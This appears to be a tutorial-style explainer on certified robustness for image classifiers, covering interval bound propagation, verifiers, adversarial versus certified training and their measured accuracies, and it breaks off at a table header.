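# Training neural networks to have non-trivial certified robustness radii

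## What a certified radius is and how it is computed

A certified radius is a distance around an input within which a mathematical proof guarantees that a classifier's prediction stays the same. The classifier here is a neural network, a function with up to many millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in an image or a piece of text and returns a score for each possible class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A network can be very accurate and still change its prediction after an alteration too small for a person to notice. The field of certified robustness tries to prove, for a given network and input, that this can't happen. Networks trained in the ordinary way usually get a certified radius at or near zero, because the proofs mostly fail on them. Researchers have therefore developed certified training, which builds the quantity used in the proof into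 either the loss (the number that training tries to make small) or the design of the network.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a classifier get it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such inputs are simple to make. They trained a logistic regression, a very simple classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. When they shifted every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that hurt accuracy most, it misclassified 99%, although people can still read digits altered by that much. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so shifting each of n pixels by ε in the worst direction changes the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. Because an image has many pixels, even a small ε can change the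 score a lot.

### Distances and perturbation sets

Proving that a network is robust to small alterations requires a definition of "small". The perturbation set provides this definition by containing every altered version of an input that a certificate must cover. For images, it is nearly always a ball, meaning every image within some distance ε of the original. Because text is discrete, its perturbation set is instead a set of sentences a few edits or word swaps away from the original.

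Work on images mostly uses two distances. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single number in them. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), illustrates that when each input has only two numbers, the ℓ∞ ball is a square and the ℓ2 ball is a disc.

When an input has thousands of numbers, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes of the same change can differ greatly. CIFAR-10, the standard test bed for this work, holds 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Shifting all of them by 8/255 is an ℓ∞ change of about 0.031 and an ℓ2 change of about 1.74. An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 allows one colour value to move by half its full range if the others stay fixed, but if all 3,072 move equally,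 each can move by only about 2.3/255. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore can't be compared directly with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, even though the first number is about sixteen times as large.

The usual ℓ∞ radii, 2/255 and 8/255, are written as fractions of 255 because computers store each colour value in a picture as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so one step is 1/255, and the two radii let every colour value change by up to two or eight steps. The true label must stay the same within the radius, because a proof that the prediction stays "cat" is worthless if the perturbation set contains pictures of dogs. RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers by their resistance to attack, uses 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) took these thresholds from the earlier literature, on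 the understanding that the true label should not change within them.

The choice of radius is also partly habit. The experiments in *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, use 8/255 because previous work did, but drop to 3/255 for greyscale images of tissue, where a larger change might alter the label or become visible. A radius of 2/255 is the easier test. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained and tested their CIFAR-10 networks at both 2/255 and 8/255.

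Accurate classification with a robustness radius of 8/255 appears to be possible on CIFAR-10. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. The smallest distance was 0.212, or about 54/255, so balls of radius 8/255 around two images of different classes are far from touching. The paper also proves that whenever classes lie at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust out to r. The measurement covers only the training images, and the theorem doesn't show how to train such a classifier. Still, if certified radii of 8/255 are hard to get, overlapping classes are probably not the reason.

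Checking every altered image is infeasible. At 8/255, each of a photograph's 3,072 colour values can take up to 17 levels, which allows up to 17 to the power 3,072 images, a number with about 3,780 digits. Proofs usually treat colour values as continuous, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) does for attacks. An attacker then has to round the result to a valid image, but a proof needs no rounding because the continuous ball contains all the valid images within the radius.

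### The margin and the two radii

The margin at an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The prediction is correct when the margin is positive. The network is robust over a perturbation set if the smallest margin in the set is positive, because then no altered input in the set can change the prediction.

The true robust radius is the distance from an input to the nearest input that the network assigns to a different class. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan et al., 2020) defines it this way for inputs that the network classifies correctly and sets it to zero for the rest. The certified radius is the largest distance up to which a given method proves that the prediction does not change, so it is a lower bound on the robust radius. Unlike the robust radius, which depends only on the network and the input, the certified radius also depends on the method, and two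 methods can give very different values for the same network.

A network can be robust around an input and still get no certificate there. Finding the exact minimum of the margin over the ball takes a lot of computation, so most methods compute a lower bound on it instead. If the margin is at least 0.2 everywhere in the ball but the lower bound is −5, the method can't certify the ball, even though the network is robust on it. These methods seldom give a radius of exactly zero, because the bound approaches the margin at the input itself as the ball shrinks, so some very small ball can be certified. But researchers usually test at a fixed radius such as 2/255, and they count an input as uncertified if its certified radius is smaller than that.

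In the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network trained on heavily altered data may be very hard to fool, yet offer no way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, because a formula gives an input's distance to the decision boundary, but its margins may be so small that tiny perturbations change its predictions. They also point out that a certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can be certified to keep making that mistake under small perturbations, so evaluations give misclassified inputs no credit.

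### Interval bounds, worked by hand

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the method that bounds the margin with the least computation. It replaces each value passing through the network with a lower and an upper limit, and computes these limits layer by layer. Typical networks alternate between two types of layer, each with its own rule for computing the limits.

An affine layer computes weighted sums and adds constants: it turns a vector z into Wz + c. Here it is convenient to write each interval as a centre μ and a half-width r. The centre goes through the layer like any ordinary input, and the half-width goes through with all the weights made positive and the constants dropped:

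new centre = Wμ + c

new half-width = |W|r

The absolute values are needed because, in the worst case, each input moves in whichever direction does harm, so a weight of −1 widens the resulting interval as much as a weight of +1. The other layer is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. It never decreases when its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new interval. The interval from −1 to 2 becomes 0 to 2, and the interval from −3 to −1 becomes the single value 0. Gowal and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

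A classifier with two inputs, a and b, and margin 2a − b has a margin of 1.5 at the point a = 1, b = 0.5. If each input can move by up to ε (an ℓ∞ ball), the margin lies in an interval centred at 1.5 with half-width |2|·ε + |−1|·ε = 3ε. The lower end, 1.5 − 3ε, is positive as long as ε is below 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.5. The bound is exact here because at ε = 0.5 an attacker can bring the margin to zero by lowering a to 0.5 and raising b to 1, so the true robust radius is also 0.5.

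The Lipschitz constant of the margin gives the same radius. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. For 2a − b under the ℓ∞ distance, it is 3, because moving both inputs by one unit in the worst directions changes the margin by 2 + 1. A margin of 1.5 therefore cannot reach zero before a distance of 1.5/3 = 0.5. Under the ℓ2 distance, the constant is the Euclidean length of the weight vector, √5 or about 2.24, so the radius is about 0.67. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) gives this exact formula for a linear classifier, dividing the size of the score by the length of the weight vector.

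The bound is exact in this simple case, but it quickly becomes loose in more complicated ones. Suppose the network computes the two class scores separately, as 3a and a + b. The margin is still 2a − b. But if we bound each score before subtracting, the first can be as low as 3 − 3ε and the second as high as 1.5 + 2ε, which leaves 1.5 − 5ε and a certified radius of 0.3. This bound is loose because it treats the scores as independent, although both depend on a, which cannot be low for one and high for the other at once. At a test radius of 0.4, the classifier is robust, but this method cannot certify it. Gowal and colleagues avoid this loss by folding the subtraction into the network's last layer before computing its bounds, which restores the radius of 0.5 here. In a deep network, the same kind of loss also occurs at the inner layers, where no such rearrangement is available.

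### Verifiers and other sources of certificates

A verifier takes a network, an input and a radius and tries to prove that the network is robust within that radius of the input. Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample, while an incomplete one may fail to prove robustness even when it holds. IBP on its own is an incomplete verifier, and De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes it as the least computationally demanding one.

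Most complete verifiers use branch and bound, which Li and colleagues describe step by step. The program first quickly computes lower and upper bounds on the smallest margin. If the lower bound is positive, the network is proved robust; if the upper bound is zero or less, it is not robust. Otherwise the program picks a ReLU whose input could be negative or positive within the perturbation set (an unstable ReLU) and splits the problem into two cases, one for each sign. Within each case that ReLU is linear, so the bounds get tighter. The program bounds both cases again and keeps splitting where necessary. Once it has split every unstable ReLU, the remaining problem is linear and can be solved exactly.

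However, the number of cases can double with every split. Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee even a constant fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would certify.

The field holds an annual competition for neural network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won. This verifier combines branch and bound with a tighter relative of IBP that passes linear functions through the network instead of numbers. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned ten points, a wrong answer lost 150 points, and a timeout or an "unknown" earned nothing. Even a verifier built on a complete method can run out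 of time, which leaves the input uncertified.

A verifier checks one radius at a time, so finding the certified radius takes repeated calls that narrow the range, as in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020). The search converges to the true robust radius with a complete verifier and to an underestimate with an incomplete one.

Bound propagation, with or without branch and bound, is one source of certificates. If a network's designer knows its Lipschitz constant, dividing the margin by that constant, as in the worked example, also gives a radius after a single ordinary pass, without a verifier. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of the input with random noise added, returns the most frequent answer, and derives a radius from how far that answer led the others. Its guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. De Palma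 notes that the Lipschitz and smoothing approaches work best for ℓ2 distances, while the work on bound propagation concentrates on ℓ∞.

All these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* distinguishes the radius that a theorem guarantees from the one that a program computes, which may be slightly too large for the guarantee to hold. Rounding also affects counterexamples. Under the 2026 competition rules, a counterexample could overturn another tool's proof only if it met the specification exactly when the organisers ran the network. A counterexample that missed by up to 0.0001 in the outputs still earned its points but did not overturn the other tool's proof.

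### What makes a radius non-trivial

A classifier that gives the same answer to every input has an unlimited robust radius wherever that answer is right. A certified radius should therefore be judged alongside standard accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. A non-trivial certified radius is one large enough to matter, such as 2/255 or 8/255, on a network that still classifies inputs usefully. Gowal and colleagues trained a network on a downscaled version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and could certify correct answers at radius 1/255 for only 6.13% of the images. They still called the result non-vacuous because a constant classifier would reach only 0.1%.

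Certified accuracy, the usual measure combining correctness and proof, is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a method proves robust at a stated radius. A constant classifier's certified accuracy is no higher than its standard accuracy, which is 10% on ten equally common classes. Because proofs can fail on robust inputs, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and robust. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the same share, since an attack may miss an adversarial example. Croce and colleagues leave certificates out of their ranking because, they argue, the lower bounds are often far too low, "especially if the certification was not part of the training process".

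Certified accuracy needs to be read alongside standard accuracy, because training that raises one tends to lower the other. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue that even reporting both accuracies for a method can mislead if they come from a single setting, because most methods have settings that trade one accuracy for the other. They instead compare the full curves of accuracy pairs that methods can attain.

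Papers on randomised smoothing often report the average certified radius, which is the mean over the test set with misclassified inputs counted as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy plotted against radius, so it doesn't depend on one chosen ε. But a few very large radii can make up for many failures. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a classifier that always predicts the same class can reach any average certified radius, given enough noisy copies to vote on.

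One worked example has two equally common classes. A constant classifier always gives the same answer and is right half the time. A useful classifier gives the right answer on 90% of the noisy copies of every input, so its majority vote should almost always be right. With 50 copies per input, the constant classifier has the higher average certified radius, 0.565 against 0.544. With 100 copies, the useful classifier leads by 0.756 to 0.750. With 200, the constant classifier leads again, by 0.913 to 0.909, and it stays ahead at all larger numbers of copies. Certified accuracy at radius 1 ranks the two correctly with many copies and the same noise level, at close to 100% for the useful classifier and 50% for the constant one.

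## Why standard and adversarial training leave small certified radii

A network can have a small certified radius either because its prediction changes close to the input, or because the prediction holds but no verifier can prove it in a reasonable time. CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network common in recent work on ℓ∞ certificates, can have either problem on CIFAR-10, depending on how it is trained. After standard training, it has adversarial examples close to most images. After adversarial training, which replaces each training image with an altered copy chosen to raise the network's loss, it resists many attacks, but verifiers can prove almost none of that resistance.

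### Ordinary training ignores sensitivity

The usual loss for training a classifier is cross-entropy. With two classes it equals log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin at the training image, and each further class adds an exponential term inside the logarithm. The loss is large when the margin is negative and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. It depends only on the scores at the training images, not on how fast those scores change nearby.

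The two-input classifier with margin 2a − b has a margin of 1.5 at the point a = 1, b = 0.5, which gives a loss of about 0.20 and a robust radius of 0.5. A classifier with margin 20a − 37b has the same margin and loss at that point, but its Lipschitz constant under the ℓ∞ distance is 57 instead of 3, which cuts the radius to about 0.026. Since the losses are equal, training on this point does not favour the robust classifier over the fragile one.

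Training for longer doesn't help much either, because it can lower the loss by scaling up the weights, which doesn't improve the radius. Multiplying the weights of the first classifier by ten gives a margin of 20a − 10b. At the same point, the margin rises to 15 and the loss drops to about 0.0000003, but the Lipschitz constant also rises tenfold, to 30, so the radius is still 15/30 = 0.5. Similarly, multiplying the weights and constants of a deep network's last layer by ten multiplies every score and any interval bound on the margin by ten. Their signs stay the same, so neither the true robust radius nor the certified radius changes.

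Training can always lower the cross-entropy loss further by increasing the margins. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, prove that the loss has no minimum at any finite scores and approaches zero only as the margins grow without limit. They state the result for adversarially altered training images, but the proof also holds for unaltered ones.

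Training on unaltered images produces little robustness. In one experiment, CNN-7 networks learned to reproduce the class probabilities of an adversarially trained network, using only unaltered images. One of them classified 81.32% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.52% under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks, at radius 8/255. Another, tested at radius 2/255, fell from 89.89% to 30.72%. Ordinary training would probably do no better, since it uses plain labels instead of a robust network's outputs. No verifier could certify the images on which AutoAttack succeeded.

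### What adversarial training changes

To penalise sensitivity, a loss must depend on more than the training image. Ideally, it would be the worst-case loss, the highest loss anywhere in the perturbation set, but computing that is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training estimates it with an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes how each pixel should change to raise the loss, moves the image a small step in that direction, returns it to the ball if it has left, and repeats. The network then trains on the resulting image with its original label. De Palma used ten PGD steps, each a quarter of the radius.

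For the two small classifiers above, an attack at radius 0.1 lowers the margin of 2a − b from 1.5 to 1.2, and the margin of 20a − 37b from 1.5 to −4.2. The losses, which were equal, become about 0.26 and 4.2, so training now strongly favours the less sensitive classifier.

Adversarial training makes real networks much harder to fool. But the attack supplies only one altered image at a time, and the loss depends only on the network's output for that image. It doesn't depend on how the layers compute that output, even though this strongly affects the radius a verifier can certify.

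### How a robust network becomes hard to verify

Interval bounds ignore how values depend on each other, as with the scores 3a and a + b. If a pixel x can move by ε in either direction, x − x is still always zero, but interval arithmetic lets the two copies of x vary independently and gives a range from −2ε to 2ε.

A network can easily contain large weights that cancel each other. For example, one neuron might compute 50x and another 49x, with the next layer subtracting the second from the first. The result is x, which can move by at most ε, but its interval bound has a half-width of 99ε. Under attack, this network behaves exactly like one that passes x along unchanged, so adversarial training does not directly penalize the large weights.

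The excess width grows with depth. Suppose a layer turns a and b into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, plus constants large enough to keep every ReLU's input positive. Two such layers together return a and b, apart from a constant, so if each input can move by ε, each output can too. But the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to √2, so every layer multiplies the half-width of the intervals by √2. The half-width is 2ε after two layers and 32ε after ten, although each output can still move by only ε. The intervals can grow much faster in wider layers, and a version of this construction with 1,024 neurons per layer multiplies the half-width by 32 at every layer.

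The linear bounds in verifiers such as α,β-CROWN avoid this problem. They would be exact on the last example because all its ReLUs are stable, meaning that each ReLU's input keeps the same sign throughout the perturbation set. These verifiers have difficulty with unstable ReLUs.

Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, set out the standard treatment. A stable ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, so a verifier can represent it exactly. If the input s of a ReLU can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the verifier replaces the ReLU with a triangle of allowed outputs:

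output ≥ 0

output ≥ s

output ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

If a ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 2, the triangle relaxation allows any output from 0 to 2/3 for an input of 0, although the real output is 0. Doubling both bounds doubles this error. The error widens the ranges in the next layer, which makes more of that layer's ReLUs unstable. The relaxation also treats each neuron separately, so it misses some of the dependence between neurons, just as interval arithmetic does when it treats the two terms of x − x as independent.

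Branch and bound removes these errors by splitting the unstable ReLUs, but twenty of them can produce about a million cases, and a hundred can produce about 10^30. A verifier that handled a thousand cases per second would get through 600,000 in ten minutes, too few to cover every case for even twenty ReLUs. Usually it doesn't have to visit every case. It may need only a few splits if the lower bound on the margin starts just below zero, but a huge number if the bound starts far below zero.

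The NP-completeness of exact verification concerns only the worst case. Some networks are far easier to verify than others, even when they compute the same function. The 2026 verification competition included a set of problems made with Relusplitter, a tool that rewrites a network to have more unstable ReLUs without changing the function it computes. A ReLU whose input z is always positive outputs z, which equals t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) for any t, so the tool can replace that ReLU with this expression. If t lies inside the range of z, both new ReLUs are unstable. The rewritten network has the same adversarial examples as the original, but Ladner and colleagues describe its robustness as harder to verify, and the verifiers got three times as long for it.

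### Certified accuracy after adversarial training

De Palma measured how much of an adversarially trained network's robustness a strong verifier can prove. The networks were CNN-7s trained with PGD and an ℓ1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss. The verifier first used interval bounds, linear bounds and an attack, then ran branch and bound for up to 600 seconds per image. The tests used CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet (200 classes) and ImageNet64 (ImageNet scaled down to 64 by 64 pixels). De Palma computed certified accuracy on the first 500 test images of each dataset.

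| Dataset | Radius | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| ImageNet64 | 1/255 | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the verifier certified 6 of 500 images for the adversarially trained network, although the network resisted AutoAttack on nearly three quarters of the test set. At 8/255 it certified none. The architecture doesn't explain this, because a CNN-7 that De Palma trained for certification, with the adversarially trained network as its teacher, reached 64.4% certified accuracy at 2/255 on the same 500 images. The initial weights probably don't explain it either, since De Palma started the adversarially trained networks from weights chosen to keep interval bounds small.

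The sample is small because these networks take a long time to verify. If the verifier had used its full ten minutes on every CIFAR-10 image that was neither successfully attacked nor proved robust at 2/255, the full test set of 10,000 images would have taken about 50 days. The zeros mean only that the verifier found no proof within ten minutes, and some of those images might be certified with more time.

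AutoAttack may also have missed adversarial examples for some of the unproved images. Melis and colleagues point out that adversarially trained networks often do worse against stronger or specially adapted attacks. Still, there is some indirect evidence that accuracy under AutoAttack is close to true robust accuracy. De Palma's CIFAR-10 network trained for certification at 8/255 had an accuracy of 36.80% under AutoAttack and a certified accuracy of 35.52% on the full test set, so AutoAttack can have missed adversarial examples for at most 1.3% of the images. The adversarially trained network may be different, but missed adversarial examples seem unlikely to explain a gap of 72 percentage points at 2/255.

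TinyImageNet is an exception, since the verifier proved robustness for about half as many images as AutoAttack failed to fool. The smaller radius can't be the whole explanation, because ImageNet64 used the same radius and had 0.0% certified accuracy. The TinyImageNet network also trained for 100 epochs (passes over the training data) instead of 30, and its ℓ1 penalty was five to ten times as strong as for the other three networks. A stronger penalty plausibly helps, because the half-width of an interval grows with the absolute values of the weights. But De Palma chose these settings to produce the best certified network from the teacher, and did not test which of them made the teacher easier to verify.

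Melis and colleagues ran a smaller test with a longer time limit. They tested five adversarially trained CNN-7s, two for CIFAR-10, one for TinyImageNet and two for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN verified none of the first ten images for any network. Ten images per network is a very small sample. If the true rate on TinyImageNet were 17.4%, as in De Palma's test, ten random images would all fail about 15% of the time, so the two results are compatible. The MNIST result is more surprising, because digits are easy to classify and the network tested at radius 0.1 kept 98.97% accuracy under AutoAttack. A network with the same architecture, trained for certification, reached 98.53% certified accuracy at that radius.

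Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) report an apparently opposite result in *Veriphi*. On CIFAR-10, they certified 94% with adversarial training "at small perturbations" and almost nothing with training on interval bounds. The first number can be consistent with De Palma's 1.2% if the perturbations are small enough. The second is hard to reconcile with other work, where networks trained on interval bounds reach a certified accuracy of about 56% at 2/255. It may reflect a problem with how that network was trained more than a weakness of the method.

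### Whether better verifiers would be enough

If adversarially trained networks are already robust, one could improve the verifiers instead of changing the training. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that complete verifiers often confirm the robustness of PGD-trained networks on inputs where common incomplete ones fail. It also notes that convex relaxations, such as the triangle relaxation, are loose on networks that were not trained against them.

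Tighter relaxations take more computation. The method of Maleki and colleagues tracks selected products of neuron values, which recovers some of the dependence that the triangles lose. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it certified more inputs than the triangles alone and was competitive with α,β-CROWN. Tracking all the products gives even tighter bounds, but it was orders of magnitude slower on a fully connected MNIST network. Tighter bounds also didn't always help verification. In De Palma's experiments on adversarially trained TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 networks, the verifier did better when it started from looser bounds that were quicker to compute.

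The 2026 competition results suggest that verifiers already struggle with networks that are much easier to verify than those from standard or adversarial training. Ladner and colleagues report on six networks that had been through certified training. With 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN still timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 images, or about 5%. The timeout rate was highest, at 14.33%, for a widened CNN-7 at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.58% for the ordinary CNN-7. The widened network had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, and the ordinary one 66.04%. If every image that timed out were robust, the widened network would be ahead, by 74.61% to 72.62%, so a better verifier might change which network looks best.

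The competition then used 60 problems from these six networks, chosen to cover a range of difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them (63.3%), the runner-up 55.0% and the next tool 33.3%. The average time limit was 360 seconds, and α,β-CROWN had already solved 42 of the 60 in the earlier runs with 1,000 seconds each. There is therefore little evidence here of a breakthrough on the hardest problems.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a perfect verifier could certify De Palma's adversarially trained network on up to 41.62% of the images, with a standard accuracy of 78.16%. The network trained for certification reached a certified accuracy of 35.52% and a standard accuracy of 55.13%. But the adversarially trained network's certified accuracy is 0.0%, and raising it to anything near 41.62% would take far stronger verifiers than those available in 2026. For now, the more practical option is to train networks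 to be easy to verify.

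## Training on interval bounds

The most direct way to make a network easy to verify is to train it on the same bound used to verify it. Interval bounds are quick enough to compute at every training step. Both the bound and the standard training method, which Gowal and colleagues published in 2018, are called interval bound propagation (IBP).

The work of Gowal and colleagues had two main forerunners. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, trained networks on a bound that was tighter than intervals but slower to compute. The perturbations of an image produce a complicated set of possible outputs, and Wong and Kolter enclosed that set in a larger convex one. If the prediction is the same throughout the larger set, none of the perturbations can change it. According to Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified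 Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) were the first to train a certifiably robust network on interval bounds. Gowal and colleagues found that plain intervals were enough for good certificates, given a different loss and a gradual start to training, although the earlier work had seemed to show that tighter bounds were necessary.

### From bounds to a loss

For each wrong class i, let mᵢ be the score of the correct class minus the score of class i. The margin is the smallest of these leads. Cross-entropy depends only on them:

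loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ))

The loss falls whenever a lead grows, so replacing every lead with its lower bound over the ball gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This bound can be too high even if the lower bound on each lead is exact, because the perturbation that brings "dog" closest to "cat" may not be the one that brings "truck" closest.

Gowal and colleagues mixed this interval loss with the ordinary loss, using a weight κ between 0 and 1:

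training loss = κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × interval loss

In one training step, the network first classifies a batch of images, which gives the ordinary loss. The program then puts an interval of ±ε around every colour value and passes the centres and half-widths through all layers except the last. It merges the subtraction of scores into the last layer to get a lower bound on the correct class's lead over each other class, and computes a second cross-entropy loss from these bounds. Backpropagation computes how each weight affects the mix of the two losses, including through the interval widths, and the optimiser adjusts the weights.

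For the small classifier with margin 2a − b, interval bounds are exact, so at ε = 0.1 the interval loss equals the loss under attack, 0.26. With κ = 1/2, the training loss is about 0.23, halfway between the interval loss and the ordinary loss.

The interval loss also penalises weights that adversarial training does not. In the earlier example with neurons computing 50x and 49x, lowering both weights by one leaves the difference unchanged, so neither the ordinary nor the adversarial loss changes. But it shrinks the half-width of the interval from 99ε to 97ε, which lowers the interval loss. Over many training steps, such changes make the network's interval bounds fairly tight.

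Two changes to the loss raised certified accuracy, most of all on small networks. Gowal and colleagues switched from an earlier loss function to cross-entropy and folded the subtraction between scores into the last layer instead of bounding each score separately. Over ten MNIST training runs per setting at radius 0.4, these changes raised median certified accuracy from 69.91% to 75.06% for their smallest network and from 81.68% to 83.67% for their largest. The method was also fast. On a small MNIST network, one pass over the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training, 8.5 for adversarial training and two minutes for a later version of Wong and Kolter's method.

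### Why training at the full radius fails

Without a gradual increase in ε, none of the MNIST networks in that experiment got above 11.35% accuracy. This is the share of 1s among the test digits, so the networks probably predicted "1" for every image.

The reason is that interval bounds are extremely loose on an untrained network. Shi and colleagues calculated how much the average interval widens at each layer. If each neuron has n inputs and the weights are random with mean zero, one layer multiplies the expected width by

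(n/2) × average size of a weight

Under Xavier initialisation, a common way of choosing the initial weights, this factor is √n/4. A convolution with 3 by 3 filters over 64 channels has n = 576 and a factor of 6, so five such layers widen the intervals by a factor of almost 8,000. One fully connected layer in their experiments had 32,768 inputs and a factor of 45.

When intervals are this wide, the quickest way to lower the loss is for the network to stop responding to the image and give a constant answer. With ten classes, a network that always gives every class the same score has intervals of zero width and a loss of log 10, or about 2.3. A network that responds to the image, but whose lower bound on every lead is −5, has an interval loss of about 7.2.

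Gowal and colleagues avoided the collapse by starting at ε = 0, where the interval loss equals the ordinary loss, and raising ε slowly. On CIFAR-10, they trained for 5,000 steps at zero, raised the radius linearly over the next 50,000, and kept it there until step 100,000. Over the same period they lowered κ from 1 to either 1/2 or 0, whichever worked better. They set the final training radius 10% above the test radius because networks trained at larger radii generalised better.

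With these schedules, IBP raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 from 21.78% to 32.04% in 2018, with a standard accuracy of 49.49%. On MNIST at radius 0.3, it raised the best certified accuracy from 80.68% to 91.95%. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, however, IBP reached 50.02%, below the 53.89% that the later version of Wong and Kolter's method had already reached.

Some of the gain at 8/255 came from adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues (2019) learned from Gowal and colleagues that this network had also been trained with a PGD loss (*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*). Interval bounds alone certified 31.56% of the images for that network and 26.48% for one trained without the PGD loss.

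The networks adapted to the bound. At a radius of 8/255, an exact solver that needs far more computation raised certified accuracy only from 31.56% to 32.04%. At 2/255, the solver raised it more, from 44.12% to 50.02%.

### Shorter schedules

The long schedule took a lot of compute, since 100,000 steps on CIFAR-10 meant 3,200 passes over the training images. Shi and colleagues shortened it by narrowing the intervals directly. They drew the initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the widening factor exactly 1 at every layer.

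Shi and colleagues also found that IBP training switches off too many neurons. If a ReLU's input is negative throughout the perturbation set, its output is always zero and its interval has no width. Training on interval bounds therefore favours these dead neurons, but a network with too many of them has less capacity to distinguish classes. To counter this, they put batch normalisation after every layer, whereas earlier networks had it in only some. Batch normalisation recentres and rescales each neuron's inputs using averages over a batch of images.

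While ε was rising, the loss included two extra penalties. One applied when the average interval in a layer grew too wide relative to the intervals in the first layer. The other applied when active and inactive neurons contributed too unequally to a layer's mean and variance. Both penalties faded to zero as ε reached its target.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a CNN-7 trained this way for 160 passes over the data reached an average accuracy of 34.42%, certified with interval bounds alone. A leading earlier method needed 2,000 passes and about 20 times as much computation to reach 33.38%. On the 160-pass schedule, plain IBP without batch normalisation reached 30.57%. Adding batch normalisation everywhere raised this to 32.99%, and the new initial weights and the two penalties together added 1.4 points. The initial weights did not help without the penalties. Kaulen and colleagues report that all the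 leading methods of 2026 use the regularisation of Shi and colleagues.

### CROWN-IBP

Another way to cope with loose intervals early in training is to start with tighter bounds. CROWN, a forerunner of the verifier α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds, which are much tighter than intervals. But it needs bounds on the input of every ReLU, and computing those by the same method takes time that grows with the square of the network's depth.

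CROWN-IBP, by Zhang and colleagues, uses intervals for the inner layers and the linear method only for the final outputs, so the time grows only in proportion to depth. While ε rises, training uses a weighted average of this bound and the pure interval bound. The weight on the interval bound is ε divided by its target, so the loss uses intervals alone once ε reaches the target.

CROWN-IBP reached 33.06% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when trained for 3,200 passes, compared with 26.48% for IBP without a PGD loss. This advantage seems to depend on long training, because in the 160-pass comparison by Shi and colleagues, a faster variant of CROWN-IBP reached 30.33%, below plain IBP with the same batch normalisation.

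### Why looser bounds trained better networks

CROWN-IBP works best when it ends with the looser bound, which is strange because a tighter bound on the worst-case loss should guide training better throughout. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues tested this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) by training the same networks with five bounds and certifying each network with the bound used to train it. They measured each bound's tightness on an ordinary MNIST network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

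| Bound used in training | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Certified accuracy, MNIST at 0.3 | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
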